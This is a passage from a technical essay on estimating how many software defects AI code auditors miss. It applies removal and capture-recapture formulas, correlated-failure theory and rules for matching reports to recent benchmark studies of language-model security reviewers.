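If maintainers fix what an auditor reports before they run it again, its findings don't repeat, but the removal formula Geer describes can still estimate the total. Lockwood and Schneider (2000), in *Stream Fish Population Estimates by Mark-and-Recapture and Depletion Methods*, explain how to use it to count fish.

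The formula follows from its assumption that each pass finds the same share $p$ of the defects still present. The first pass finds $n_1=pN$ and the second finds $n_2=p(N-n_1)$. Subtracting gives $n_1-n_2=pn_1$, so $p=(n_1-n_2)/n_1$ and

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1}{p}=\frac{n_1^2}{n_1-n_2}$$

with an estimated variance of

$$\frac{n_1^2\,n_2^2\,(n_1+n_2)}{(n_1-n_2)^4}$$

If the passes find 20 defects and then 10, $p$ is 0.5 and the estimated total is 40, with a standard error of 11, so an estimated ten remain. If the second pass finds none, $p$ is 1, the total is 20 and the variance is zero, which implies that the maintainers have fixed every defect. People who trust a tool because it has stopped finding defects reason the same way. In August, that reasoning would have led curl's maintainers to trust two clean reports that were wrong.

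The reasoning is sound if the assumption holds. If the code had 40 defects and each pass had a 50% chance of finding each defect still present, a second pass would miss all 20 defects left by the first about once in a million times. But if the code has 50 defects, 20 that the auditor always finds and 30 that it never finds, the passes again find 20 and then none, and the estimate is too low by 30.

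As Lockwood and Schneider point out, you can't check the assumption with only two removal passes. Peterson, Thurow and Guzevich (2004), in *An Evaluation of Multipass Electrofishing for Estimating the Abundance of Stream-Dwelling Salmonids*, tested it by releasing known numbers of marked trout in 43 streams and catching them with an electric current. The first pass caught 28% of the marked fish on average, and the share fell by a factor of about 1.7 with each further pass. The removal method underestimated the number of fish by 88% on average.

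The trout seem to have reacted to being shocked. Fixing the defects that are easy to find has a similar effect, because the auditor then finds a smaller share of those that remain.

An owner can learn more by also running the auditor again on the original, unfixed code. Lockwood and Schneider similarly recommend marking the first catch of fish and putting it back. In their example, the first catch is 100 fish and the second is 80, of which 10 have marks. The removal formula, using the 70 unmarked fish as the second catch, gives a total of 333, while the Chapman formula gives 744. A gap this large suggests that the fish were not equally easy to catch both times. In an audit, a second run on the original code should report most of the 20 known defects again. If it reports none, the run has probably failed, and a clean report on the fixed code may also be the result of a failed run.

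### Five runs that agreed completely

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) compared repeated runs with a list of 44 known findings in ten small JavaScript applications. The list came from Snyk Code, a static analyser made by their employer, the security company Snyk. Snyk Code examines code without running it and gives the same output every time. Five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models then each audited every application five times with the same instructions, for a total of 250 runs.

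Claude Opus 4.6, on its medium setting, matched 25 of the 44 reference findings, and it matched the same 25 in every run. With no singletons, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new match is zero. The jackknife and Chao's formula both give a total of 25, and so does the removal formula, since a second pass would have added nothing. All of these estimates imply that Opus had missed nothing, yet it never matched the other 19. (The study gives this configuration's recall as 68% rather than 25/44, or 57%, probably because it averages over the applications.)

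The misses depended on the type of flaw. Opus matched every SQL injection and command injection on the list, but no cases of insecure transport or faulty input sanitisation, and only 8% of the missing limits on resource use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 36 reference findings on each of its two settings, including at least 11 of the 19 that Opus missed. Opus did little better on its high setting, matching 26. In the largest application, it missed every path traversal (a flaw that lets a user reach files outside the intended folder) in all five runs.

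The models also reported 161 different findings that were not on Snyk's list, and these were much less consistent:

| Runs that reported the finding | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 23 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 22 |

Counting repeats, this makes 355 reports, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report is a new finding is 80/355, or 23%. One more run of every configuration on every application should add about 80/5 = 16 new findings. Chao's formula gives an estimated total of 268 findings, 107 of which have yet to appear.

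On their medium settings, Sonnet produced 60 of the 161 and reported 37 of those only once, while Opus produced five and reported each more than once. Sonnet matched 11 more of the reference findings than Opus did, but an owner who judged completeness by how often findings repeated would conclude that Opus had finished and Sonnet had not.

Repetition also doesn't show whether a finding is real. In one application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection in a function that only prints its input and never contacts a database. In another, all 25 reported one that Snyk Code had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real.

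Snyk sells the tool that defined the reference set, and the study recommends using such tools alongside language models. The 44 findings are not a full count of the defects, and some of the 161 others are probably real.

The matching rules also treated the two groups differently. A model got credit for a reference finding if it named the same type of flaw, even in a different part of the code. Two reports outside the reference set counted as the same finding only if they also agreed on the file and line. This probably explains part of why 85% of the reference matches appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of the other findings. The looser rule for reference findings also means that Opus may have missed more than 19 of them.

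The applications were small, and Anthropic has since released newer models, so the rates are out of date. Perfect repetition is also unusual. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran several models three times each, and none gave the same results every time. But even one auditor that gives the same results every run and still misses defects shows that consistent results don't establish high recall.

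### What repetition measures

The removal formula can very accurately estimate how many bugs an auditor is able to find. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce 100 known bugs in the Linux kernel. It reproduced 56 on the first run and seven more on the second, so the formula gives 56²/(56 − 7) = 64. Another attempt at the remaining bugs added one and further attempts added none, so the final count matched the estimate. The estimate did not include the other 36 real bugs, which the agent never reproduced. Reproducing a known bug is a different task from finding an unknown one, but the count of successes levels off in the same way in both.

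Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each configuration twice. Depending on the configuration, 35% to 83% of the confirmed vulnerabilities from the two runs appeared in both. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate based on this overlap implies that two runs find at least 77% of the total, but the best configuration found only 60% of the vulnerabilities that all 24 configurations found together.

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, show where such a gap can come from. Their harness, developed at IBM, uses rules based on past vulnerabilities to pick out suspicious places in the code, then discards those that look harmless. A small model, GPT-5 mini, judges the rest. They ran the harness ten times on an old version of Pillow, an image library for Python, and the model judged the same 8,115 places each time.

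Each run reported between 125 and 147 places as vulnerable. Together the ten runs reported 243 different places, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. An eleventh run should therefore add about five or six new places (55/10). Chao's formula gives a total of about 302. Wu and colleagues stress that this is the number of places their system could report, not the number of vulnerabilities in Pillow.

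Developers had since disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version, which made it possible to check the difference. Only five of these were among the 8,115 places. A typical run reported one of the five, and the ten runs together reported four. Repetition raised recall from one in 21 to four in 21, and further runs could add at most one more. Of the other 16, the harness had never picked out 14 and had discarded two as harmless. A stronger model would not have found these 16 either, because the harness would not have passed them to it.

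If every run is clean, there are no findings to divide by and the Good-Turing estimate is undefined. The owner can still apply the reasoning behind the rule of three to whole runs. After ten clean runs, the owner can be 95% confident that the chance of the next run finding anything is below 26%, and after 100 clean runs, below 3%. These limits apply to further runs of the same auditor. The code could still contain any number of defects that this auditor cannot find.

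## When reviewers miss the same defects

A second auditor may find defects that the first never would, but it often misses many of the defects the first one missed, even if neither has seen the other's work. The overlap between their reports then makes the search look more thorough than it was.

### Why separate reviewers find the same defects

The theory comes from *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works as long as most versions don't fail on the same input. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that failures tend to coincide even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and every team's program is more likely to fail on those.

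The same reasoning applies to audits, with defects in place of inputs and misses in place of failures. Suppose reviewer A finds defect $i$ with probability $a_i$ and reviewer B finds it with probability $b_i$. They work separately, so both find it with probability $a_ib_i$. The average of this over all the defects is

$$\overline{ab}=\bar a\,\bar b+\mathrm{cov}(a,b)$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the reviewers' average rates, and the *covariance* is the average of $(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)$. It is positive if the defects that A finds easily tend to be easy for B too. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a given input is equally hard for every team, so the covariance is the variance in difficulty, which can't be negative.

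The Lincoln-Petersen estimate leaves the covariance out. For average counts, it gives

$$\hat N=N\cdot\frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\bar a\,\bar b+\mathrm{cov}(a,b)}$$

In the program with 100 defects, each reviewer finds each of the 50 easy defects with probability 0.9 and each of the 50 hard ones with probability 0.1. Each reviewer's average is 0.5, and every defect's probability is 0.4 away from that average, so the covariance is 0.4², or 0.16. The expected overlap is therefore 100 × (0.25 + 0.16) = 41 defects instead of 25, which lowers the estimate from 100 to 61.

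The estimate fails because A's list is a biased sample of the defects. About 45 of the 50 defects on it are easy, so B finds 82% of the 50, although B's recall for the whole program is 50%.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods (*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, 1989). What is difficult with one method may be easy with another (*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*). The covariance can then be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

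Two reviewers could likewise have opposite strengths. Suppose A has a 90% chance of finding each of 50 defects and a 10% chance of finding each of the other 50, while B's chances are reversed. The covariance between their chances across the 100 defects is then −0.16.

| Reviewers | Found by both | Found by one only | Found in total | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths | 41 | 18 | 59 | 2 | 41 |
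| Equal chance for every defect | 25 | 50 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| Opposite strengths | 9 | 82 | 91 | 187 | 9 |

Every reviewer in this table has a recall of 50%. The pair with the same strengths finds the fewest defects but gets the lowest estimate of how many were missed. The pair with opposite strengths finds the most defects but gets the highest estimate.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

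Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working without communicating, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misrepresenting it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

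*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, and each wrote one program to the original specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests that Knight and Leveson had also required for entry to the experiment.

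On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. If the others had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 115 times, but this happened 429 times. Many of the faulty programs, including programs by different agents and in different languages, made the same geometric mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

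Writing a program is a different task from auditing one, so these failure rates don't apply to audits, but the same kind of mistake may well occur in both. A model that treats an incorrect circle formula as correct when writing code might also accept that formula when reviewing someone else's code.

### What makes two AI reviewers different

Owners can vary their AI reviewers in several ways, and some make the reviews much more independent than others. Running the same model again may add no independence. In Snyk's test, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the same 25 findings in all five runs.

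*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these changes. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, and the study kept only programs that passed three basic tests. It then simulated majority votes among three programs for the same problem. When all three programs came from one model, voting achieved 27% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with 44% when they came from at least two models.

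Changing the prompt made little difference. The models received a plain request, a request to reason step by step, or a request for an unconventional solution. Groups of programs written with one prompt achieved 41% of the possible improvement, and groups with mixed prompts 44%. But all three prompts set the same task. Telling one auditor to look for memory errors and another for faulty permission checks would be a much larger change.

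Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest allowed size. This is a bad sign for audits, because vulnerabilities often involve unusual inputs. Failures that look different can also have a common cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most took the same mistaken approach.

Using models from different developers seems to reduce shared failures only modestly. Four of the five agent systems that Ron and colleagues tested each ran only one developer's models, so comparing systems roughly compares developers. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same system, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different systems.

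*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. In another set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. After allowing for the models' accuracy, sharing a developer raised agreement by about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second, so most of the agreement also appears between models from different developers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links them.

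This measure is only indirect evidence about audits. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but an owner needs to know how often both miss the same defect. Some of the agreement may also come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

The studies disagree about whether stronger models make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models do, even if their developers and designs differ. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, and suggest that stronger models avoid the simple mistakes that weaker ones share. Neither study included the best models of late 2026, so it isn't clear which pattern holds for current auditors.

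A second model can still be worth paying for when its failures are correlated with the first one's. For the programs that Ron and colleagues tested, taking a majority vote among three programs reduced average failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Correlated failures do more harm to an estimate of how many defects remain than to the search for defects.

### Reviewers that specialise

The programming studies contain little evidence of opposite strengths. Even the least correlated pair of models in Nogueira and colleagues' study failed together more often than chance predicts. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 50 of the 158 pairs from different systems had a correlation of zero or below, which independent failures would produce without any specialisation. Most of the faulty programs failed on fewer than 1,000 of the million inputs, and two independent programs that each fail on 400 inputs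 would usually have no failing input in common.

Auditors may specialise more than programmers do, because an auditor chooses where to look. In Semgrep's test, Opus and Qwen each did well on a bug that the other nearly always missed. In the Echo study, GLM-5.3 never opened the code that contained one of Mythos's findings.

Some systems use specialists by design, such as Cloudflare's, where each hunter agent looks for one class of attack. Suppose an owner treats two such agents as separate reviewers, and one reports 20 injection flaws while the other reports 20 memory errors. Their lists can't overlap, so Chapman's formula gives 21 × 21 / 1 − 1 = 440 defects, regardless of how many the code contains. The lists also can't overlap if a harness gives each agent different files. To use the overlap, the owner would have to count the whole team as one reviewer and compare it with a second team that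 searches for the same things in the same code.

### Why the overlap can't reveal the dependence

An owner might hope to measure the dependence from the reports and correct for it. Statisticians usually describe dependence between lists with a *log-linear model*, which writes the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. For two reviewers, let $x$ be 1 if A found the defect and 0 if not, and let $y$ do the same for B. The expected count $m_{xy}$ is then given by

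$$\log m_{xy}=\lambda_0+\lambda_A x+\lambda_B y+\lambda_{AB}\,xy$$

The last term is the *interaction*, and $e^{\lambda_{AB}}$ is the odds ratio between the reviewers. The model has four unknowns, but the reports give only three counts. Setting the interaction to zero makes the model solvable and yields the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

With three reviewers there are seven counts and eight unknowns, including an interaction for each pair and one for all three together. Analysts usually set the three-way interaction to zero, which still lets every pair be dependent. If $n_{101}$ is the number of defects found by the first and third reviewers but not the second, and so on, the estimated number missed is

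$$\hat n_{000}=\frac{n_{111}\,n_{100}\,n_{010}\,n_{001}}{n_{110}\,n_{101}\,n_{011}}$$

This formula assumes that the odds ratio between the first two reviewers is the same for defects the third found as for those it missed. In the program with 50 easy and 50 hard defects, three reviewers miss 36.5 defects on average, and the formula gives the same number when applied to average counts. The numbers match only because each reviewer's chances of finding an easy defect (90%) and a hard one (10%) happen to add up to 100%. If the chance of finding a hard defect is 5% instead, the reviewers miss 43 defects on average and the formula gives 10.

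The formula is also unstable when counts are small. Echo's three models found only one issue in common, so a second shared issue would have doubled the estimate. Analysts often drop more interactions to get steadier results, but this makes the estimate wrong if those interactions are real.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain why no data can test the choice. Suppose the code has $N$ defects, the reviewers find $n$ of them, and each defect has a probability $\pi_0$ of escaping everyone. The probability of the reviewers' results is the product of two factors:

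- The probability of finding $n$ defects out of $N$, which depends on $N$ and $\pi_0$.
- The probability that those $n$ defects are divided among the reviewers as they were, which depends on neither.

Only the second factor contains information about overlap. The first has one observed number and two unknowns, the total number of defects and the chance $\pi_0$ that each escapes every reviewer. If the reviewers found 59 defects, the program might have 61 with a 3% chance of each escaping, 100 with a 41% chance, or 590 with a 90% chance. The overlaps could be identical in all three cases, so something outside the data has to link the overlaps to $\pi_0$. Adding reviewers doesn't change this, because the data never include the defects that all of them missed.

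A model that fits the observed counts well can therefore give a badly wrong total. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show how much the choice of assumption matters using four lists of civilian casualties in the Kosovo war, which together recorded 4,400 people. Setting the four-way interaction to zero gives an estimate of 16,941 casualties. Assuming instead that two of the lists, from separate interview projects, are independent gives 9,691. They prefer the second assumption because the two projects covered similar areas and made no effort to include or avoid each other's witnesses. These facts about how the interviewers worked cannot be inferred from the counts.

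In *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model*, Chun (2006) proposes a method for software inspections that uses the correlations between inspectors. In Chun's numerical analysis, the method did better than models that treat inspectors' detections as independent. But any such method needs an assumption about how the defects that someone found relate to the defects that everyone missed.

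Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that nobody should publish an estimate from a dataset unless someone can justify an assumption for that dataset. This would rule out publishing a single-number estimate for most AI audits today.

### Giving a range

An owner can instead calculate the estimate for several plausible levels of dependence. With two reviewers, let $n_{11}$ be the number of defects both found, $n_{10}$ the number only the first found, and $n_{01}$ the number only the second found. The number both missed is then

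$$n_{00}=\text{odds ratio}\times\frac{n_{10}\,n_{01}}{n_{11}}$$

In the example with easy and hard defects, the reviewers found 41 in common and nine each alone:

| Odds ratio | Estimated missed | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 61 | 97% |
| 2 | 4 | 63 | 94% |
| 5 | 10 | 69 | 86% |
| 20 | 40 | 99 | 60% |

The true odds ratio is 41 × 41 / (9 × 9), or about 21, even though the reviewers worked separately. Smaller differences between defects produce much lower values. If each reviewer finds easy defects 80% of the time and hard ones 20%, the odds ratio is 4.5, and at 70% and 30% it is 1.9. If both reviewers skip a folder full of defects, the odds ratio has no upper limit.

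A third reviewer can put a lower bound on the odds ratio by finding some of the defects that the first two missed. In the example, a third reviewer with the same strengths finds 4.5 of them on average. Using 4.5 as the number missed gives an odds ratio of 41 × 4.5 / (9 × 9), or 2.3. The owner then knows that the first two reviewers are not independent, but not that the true odds ratio is nine times higher.

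*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) turns this approach into intervals that also allow for chance. The user states the lowest and highest odds ratios they consider credible for each pair of lists, and the method keeps every total compatible with those limits and the counts.

They applied it to people who inject drugs in Brussels, using lists from a field survey, two treatment centres and a crisis shelter. The lists contained 306 different people. Conventional log-linear models gave totals between 370 and 880, depending on which interactions they included. Treating the survey and shelter lists as independent gave a total of 272, fewer than the number of people already on the lists.

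| Allowed odds ratio for each pair of lists | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|
| 1/3 to 3 | 313 to 542 |
| 1/5 to 5 | 306 to 761 |
| 1/10 to 10 | 306 to 1,311 |

Ruling out negative dependence, which restricts the odds ratio to between 1 and 10, raises the lower limit to 436 but barely changes the upper limit.

Sun and colleagues accept wide intervals like these, giving up precision for credibility. The usual alternative is to choose the log-linear model that best fits the counts. In their simulations, the 95% intervals from that method contained the true total at most about 80% of the time, so they would give an owner false confidence. Wide intervals can still be enough for a decision. For example, an owner who would pay for another audit if more than one defect might remain can order one whichever row of the odds-ratio table is right.

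A more serious weakness is that someone has to choose the highest credible odds ratio, and the interval can miss the true total if that choice is too low. An owner can get evidence for the choice by giving both reviewers code with known defects and counting how many defects both reviewers miss.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested such ranges on actions by AI agents, rather than defects, in runs where the true total was known. Each of the 277 runs contained between 316 and 353 actions, and on average about 7% of them were missing from every log. With an assumed odds ratio of 1, the interval contained the true count in 250 runs. Allowing values up to 1.5 raised this to 271 runs and widened the average interval from 24 actions to 40. Theodoro chose these limits after seeing the results, so this is not a fair test of how well someone could choose them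 in advance.

A limit as low as 1.5 worked because the experiment compared logs of the actions with the final state of the system, and these miss actions for very different reasons. The logs lost entries when the software that forwarded them stopped, and the final state can't show an action that a later one undid. When Theodoro used only two logs that lost entries in the same outages, and assumed they were independent, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. For code, a language model and a fuzzer might make a similarly good pair, because a fuzzer doesn't need to understand the code to make it crash.

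### Clean reports from dependent reviewers

Like the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, the range formula is undefined if both reports are clean. It also fails if two auditors report exactly the same defects, because $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ are then zero, which makes the estimate zero whatever the odds ratio.

The covariance still matters for clean reports if the owner knows the reviewers' recall from elsewhere. To get the chance that both miss a defect, the owner multiplies the reviewers' average miss rates and adds the same covariance. For two reviewers with a recall of 0.5 each, the zero-findings limit is 2.2 defects if they are independent. It rises to 3.4 if they have the same strengths, as in the example, and to 4.3 if they always find and miss the same defects. It falls to 1.2 if they have opposite strengths.

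Dependence matters more as the number of reviewers grows. Ten independent reviewers, each with a recall of 0.5, would all miss a given defect about one time in a thousand. If the reviewers instead all find the same half of the defects easy and the other half hard, they would all miss a randomly chosen defect 17% of the time. Ten clean reports then could not rule out one defect at the 5% level.

These figures apply when a remaining defect is as likely to be easy to find as hard. In a project like curl, earlier audits have removed many of the easy ones. If only hard defects remain, each reviewer's recall falls from 50% to 10%, and two clean reports are compatible with as many as 14 defects.

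## Matching reports and removing false ones

Every overlap estimate depends on how the owner removed false reports and matched the rest. Mistakes in either step can change the estimate as much as dependence between the reviewers does.

### How each error changes the estimate

Suppose a program has 40 real defects, and two independent reviewers find 20 each, with 10 in common. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, which is correct. Together the reviewers found 30 defects and missed 10. The table shows what the owner would calculate from the same two reviews after various errors.

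| Error | A's list | B's list | In common | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Each reviewer adds ten false reports, all different | 30 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 40 |
| Both reviewers add the same ten false reports | 30 | 30 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| The owner treats five pairs of different defects as the same | 20 | 20 | 15 | 27 | 2 |
| The owner fails to match five of the shared defects | 20 | 20 | 5 | 80 | 45 |

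If a share $q_A$ of A's reports and $q_B$ of B's are real, and no false report appears on both lists, the estimate is the true total divided by $q_Aq_B$. Here both shares are two thirds, so the estimate is 9/4 of the true total. False reports that appear on both lists are harder to notice because they barely change the estimated total. But they halve the estimated number of missed defects, because the owner takes them as a sign that the reviewers agree.

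Matching errors affect the estimate only by changing the overlap. If the owner identifies a share $s$ of the true matches, and a share $c$ of the matches they declare are correct, the estimate is multiplied by $c/s$. For example, if the owner identifies all ten true matches but also declares five wrong ones, $s$ is 1 and $c$ is two thirds, so an estimate of 40 falls to 27.

Census statisticians have the same problem when they link lists of people by name and date of birth. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) describes many methods that correct for imperfect links. Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, proposes a simple correction with a variance formula, which also helps decide how many records to match a second time as a check. But the usual corrections assume that neither list contains entries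 that don't belong, so an owner would have to remove the false reports first.

### Counting links in a Lean proof

A November 2026 study measured the effect of false entries on a much larger scale. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. After the release of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 175,000 files, volunteers began deleting *declarations* (named definitions and theorems) that nothing seemed to use. One volunteer deleted eight after a text search that missed names following a dot. This broke the build, and three minutes later a second change restored six of them.

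*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* examines how well capture-recapture could count such uses from the text. In 1,000 randomly chosen files, the compiled version of the proof recorded 74,660 cases of a file using a declaration from another file. The study treated these cases as both the first reviewer's list and the true total. A simple text search, serving as the second reviewer, proposed 14,704 uses, of which 12,025 (82%) were real. Most of its mistakes came from similarly named declarations in different parts of the proof.

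Chapman's formula then gives about 91,300 uses, or 1.22 times the true number. The usual 95% interval, 90,654 to 91,930, is narrow because the overlap is large, but it misses the true total by about 16,000. In a more careful search, 87% of the proposals were real, and the estimate was 1.14 times the true number.

These ratios follow from the design. If the first list contains all $C$ uses, and the search proposes $T$ uses of which $M$ are real, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is $CT/M$. Dividing by the true total $C$ leaves $T/M$, which is one divided by the share of proposals that are real. The ratio doesn't depend on the share of uses each search found, which was 16% for the simple search and 45% for the careful one. According to the study, the result is therefore an algebraic identity rather than a discovery, and it doesn't test the method when both lists are incomplete, as they ordinarily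 are. The result is useful because it shows that a plausible share of false entries causes a large error that the interval doesn't reveal.

### When two reports describe the same defect

Two correct reports of one defect can look quite different. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C program. A helper function is supposed to reserve memory, but if a caller asks for zero bytes it returns a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. The calling function, in another file, uses the pointer on lines 9 and 12 without checking whether it is null, and either use can crash the program. Line 12 also uses a second pointer, which can be null for an unrelated reason.

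| Two reports | Same defect? | Matching by type | Matching by line | Matching by root cause or by fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unchecked memory request crashes line 9; it crashes line 12 | Yes | Same | Different | Same |
| The helper returns a null pointer; the caller crashes on line 9 | Yes | Same | Different | Same |
| The first pointer crashes line 12; the second pointer crashes line 12 | No | Same | Same | Different |

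Matching by line gets all three pairs wrong. Matching by type gets two right, but it would also merge every other null-pointer defect in the program. It can also treat one flaw as two. Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time*, notes that two labels in the standard catalogue of weaknesses fit the same template-injection flaw, so her benchmark matches by family of weakness, together with the file and, where they apply, the web address and function.

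Root causes describe the defect itself, but reviewers can get them wrong. *Beyond True or False* (2026) describes a model that correctly labeled a function vulnerable but identified the wrong line as the cause and described the faulty one as "good practice". This counts as finding the defect under a loose matching rule, but under a strict one it is a false report and the real defect was missed.

A more practical test is whether one fix removes both problems. Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, its rules for paid audit competitions, treat two findings as duplicates if fixing the root cause "in a reasonable manner" would remove both. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) tell the organisations that assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities to consider whether each can be fixed independently.

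This test needs care when one cause affects many places. If twenty functions called the helper without checking its result, the maintainers could change the helper once or add a check to each function, so the count could be one or twenty. Galea Curmi and Wilde describe a similar case in the program they audited, where a caller could make the program send requests to an unintended server. An old route skipped the checks, another check covered only one spelling of a setting, and the program followed redirects automatically. They counted one vulnerability, whose root cause was that no single check covered the final address. A maintainer who patched each gap separately might have counted three.

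A report that chains two flaws together can match two other reports that don't match each other. Suppose that on the photo-sharing service, an attacker can steal a login session through a comment, and old sessions stay valid after a password change. Reviewer A reports these together as a permanent account takeover, while reviewer B reports them separately. Fixing either flaw stops A's attack, so A's report matches both of B's. But fixing one flaw leaves the other, so B's reports don't match each other. The owner has to split A's report into two before matching, as Galea Curmi and Wilde did with bundled reports. The CVE Program counts two conditions as one vulnerability if neither does any harm without the other. Its example is a buffer overflow that happens only when a number has already overflowed.

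### Choosing the rule before the audit

The one-fix test is the best of these rules for an estimate. It counts repairs, which the owner will have to pay for, and it doesn't depend on how a reviewer words or labels a finding. The owner can also check whether two reports match by applying the patch for one and trying the exploit from the other. The main drawback is that a cause with twenty vulnerable call sites gives a reviewer twenty chances to notice it, so the defects differ more in how easy they are to find.

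The owner should write down the rule before seeing any reports, including where to assume the fix would go and how to handle doubtful cases. In the example with 40 defects, suppose five more pairs may match. The estimate is 40 if none of them match and 27 if all of them do, so an owner who decides afterwards can choose the more convenient answer.

Rules that others use for doubtful matches may not suit this estimate. The CVE Program assigns a single number when it is unclear whether two issues can be fixed independently. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a competition system that merged two crashes if two out of three language models classified them as the same, because duplicate submissions lowered its score. Both practices favour merging, which makes an audit look more complete when the merged reports come from different reviewers. An owner with doubtful pairs can instead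 calculate the estimate once with the pairs merged and once with them separate, and report the range.

Language models can apply the one-fix rule well. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared 307 findings with bugs that maintainers had later fixed. Of the 17,177 possible pairs, experts had confirmed 67 as matches. A simple filter removed most pairs, and a model then judged whether fixing either bug would also fix the other. On average, it identified 97.6% of the true matches, and 98.8% of the matches it declared were correct. Errors of that size would raise a Lincoln-Petersen estimate by about 1%.

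A stricter matching rule gave worse results. Sun, Xie and colleagues had a model decide whether a report cited every key line of a known vulnerability and correctly described how it arises. The model's decisions agreed with those of human experts on 66% to 78% of reports, depending on which model had written the reports. The two tests used different material, so they don't show that one rule is easier to apply. But an owner who relies on a model for matching needs to check a sample of its decisions by hand.

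### What counts as real

Paina and colleagues also found that the number of findings counted as real defects depends heavily on who judges them. They collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 projects had fixed over 18 months, then ran coding agents on the code as it stood at the start of that period. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug the maintainers had fixed. But a panel of language models, told to produce a working demonstration of each bug, confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings. Human graders agreed with the panel on 93% of the findings that both could settle.

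Most of these unmatched bugs are probably real, but the maintainers may never fix them. Paina and colleagues estimate that only 21% to 27% of the agents' findings would match a bug fixed within ten years. The number of bugs the maintainers would fix is therefore much smaller than the number a model panel would confirm.

Reviewers disagreed even about the list of fixed bugs. In a sample of 100, a human reviewer rejected 12 as incorrect and a model rejected 17, but they had only six rejections in common.

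A working exploit is stronger evidence than a model's opinion, but it isn't conclusive. Galea Curmi and Wilde required a successful demonstration before counting a new finding as confirmed. They accept that a maintainer may regard some of these findings as a tolerable risk, or may already block the attack with protections outside the code. When Anthropic's scanner reported defects in curl, the maintainers similarly classed most of the real ones as ordinary bugs.

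Severity is even less settled. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports Echo's figures for 27 of Mythos's findings with CVE numbers. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but only one of those ratings held after independent scoring and the maintainers' own reviews. The maintainers of Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, lowered a rating from critical to low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. An estimate of how many critical defects remain could therefore change several-fold depending on who assigns the ratings.

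The owner first has to define what is being counted. One usable definition is "defects in this version, counted one per fix, that an outside attacker can trigger and that we can demonstrate on a test copy." The word "vulnerabilities" is too vague unless it comes with a rule for deciding what qualifies. Reports from both reviewers then have to meet the same definition.

### Filters that remove real defects

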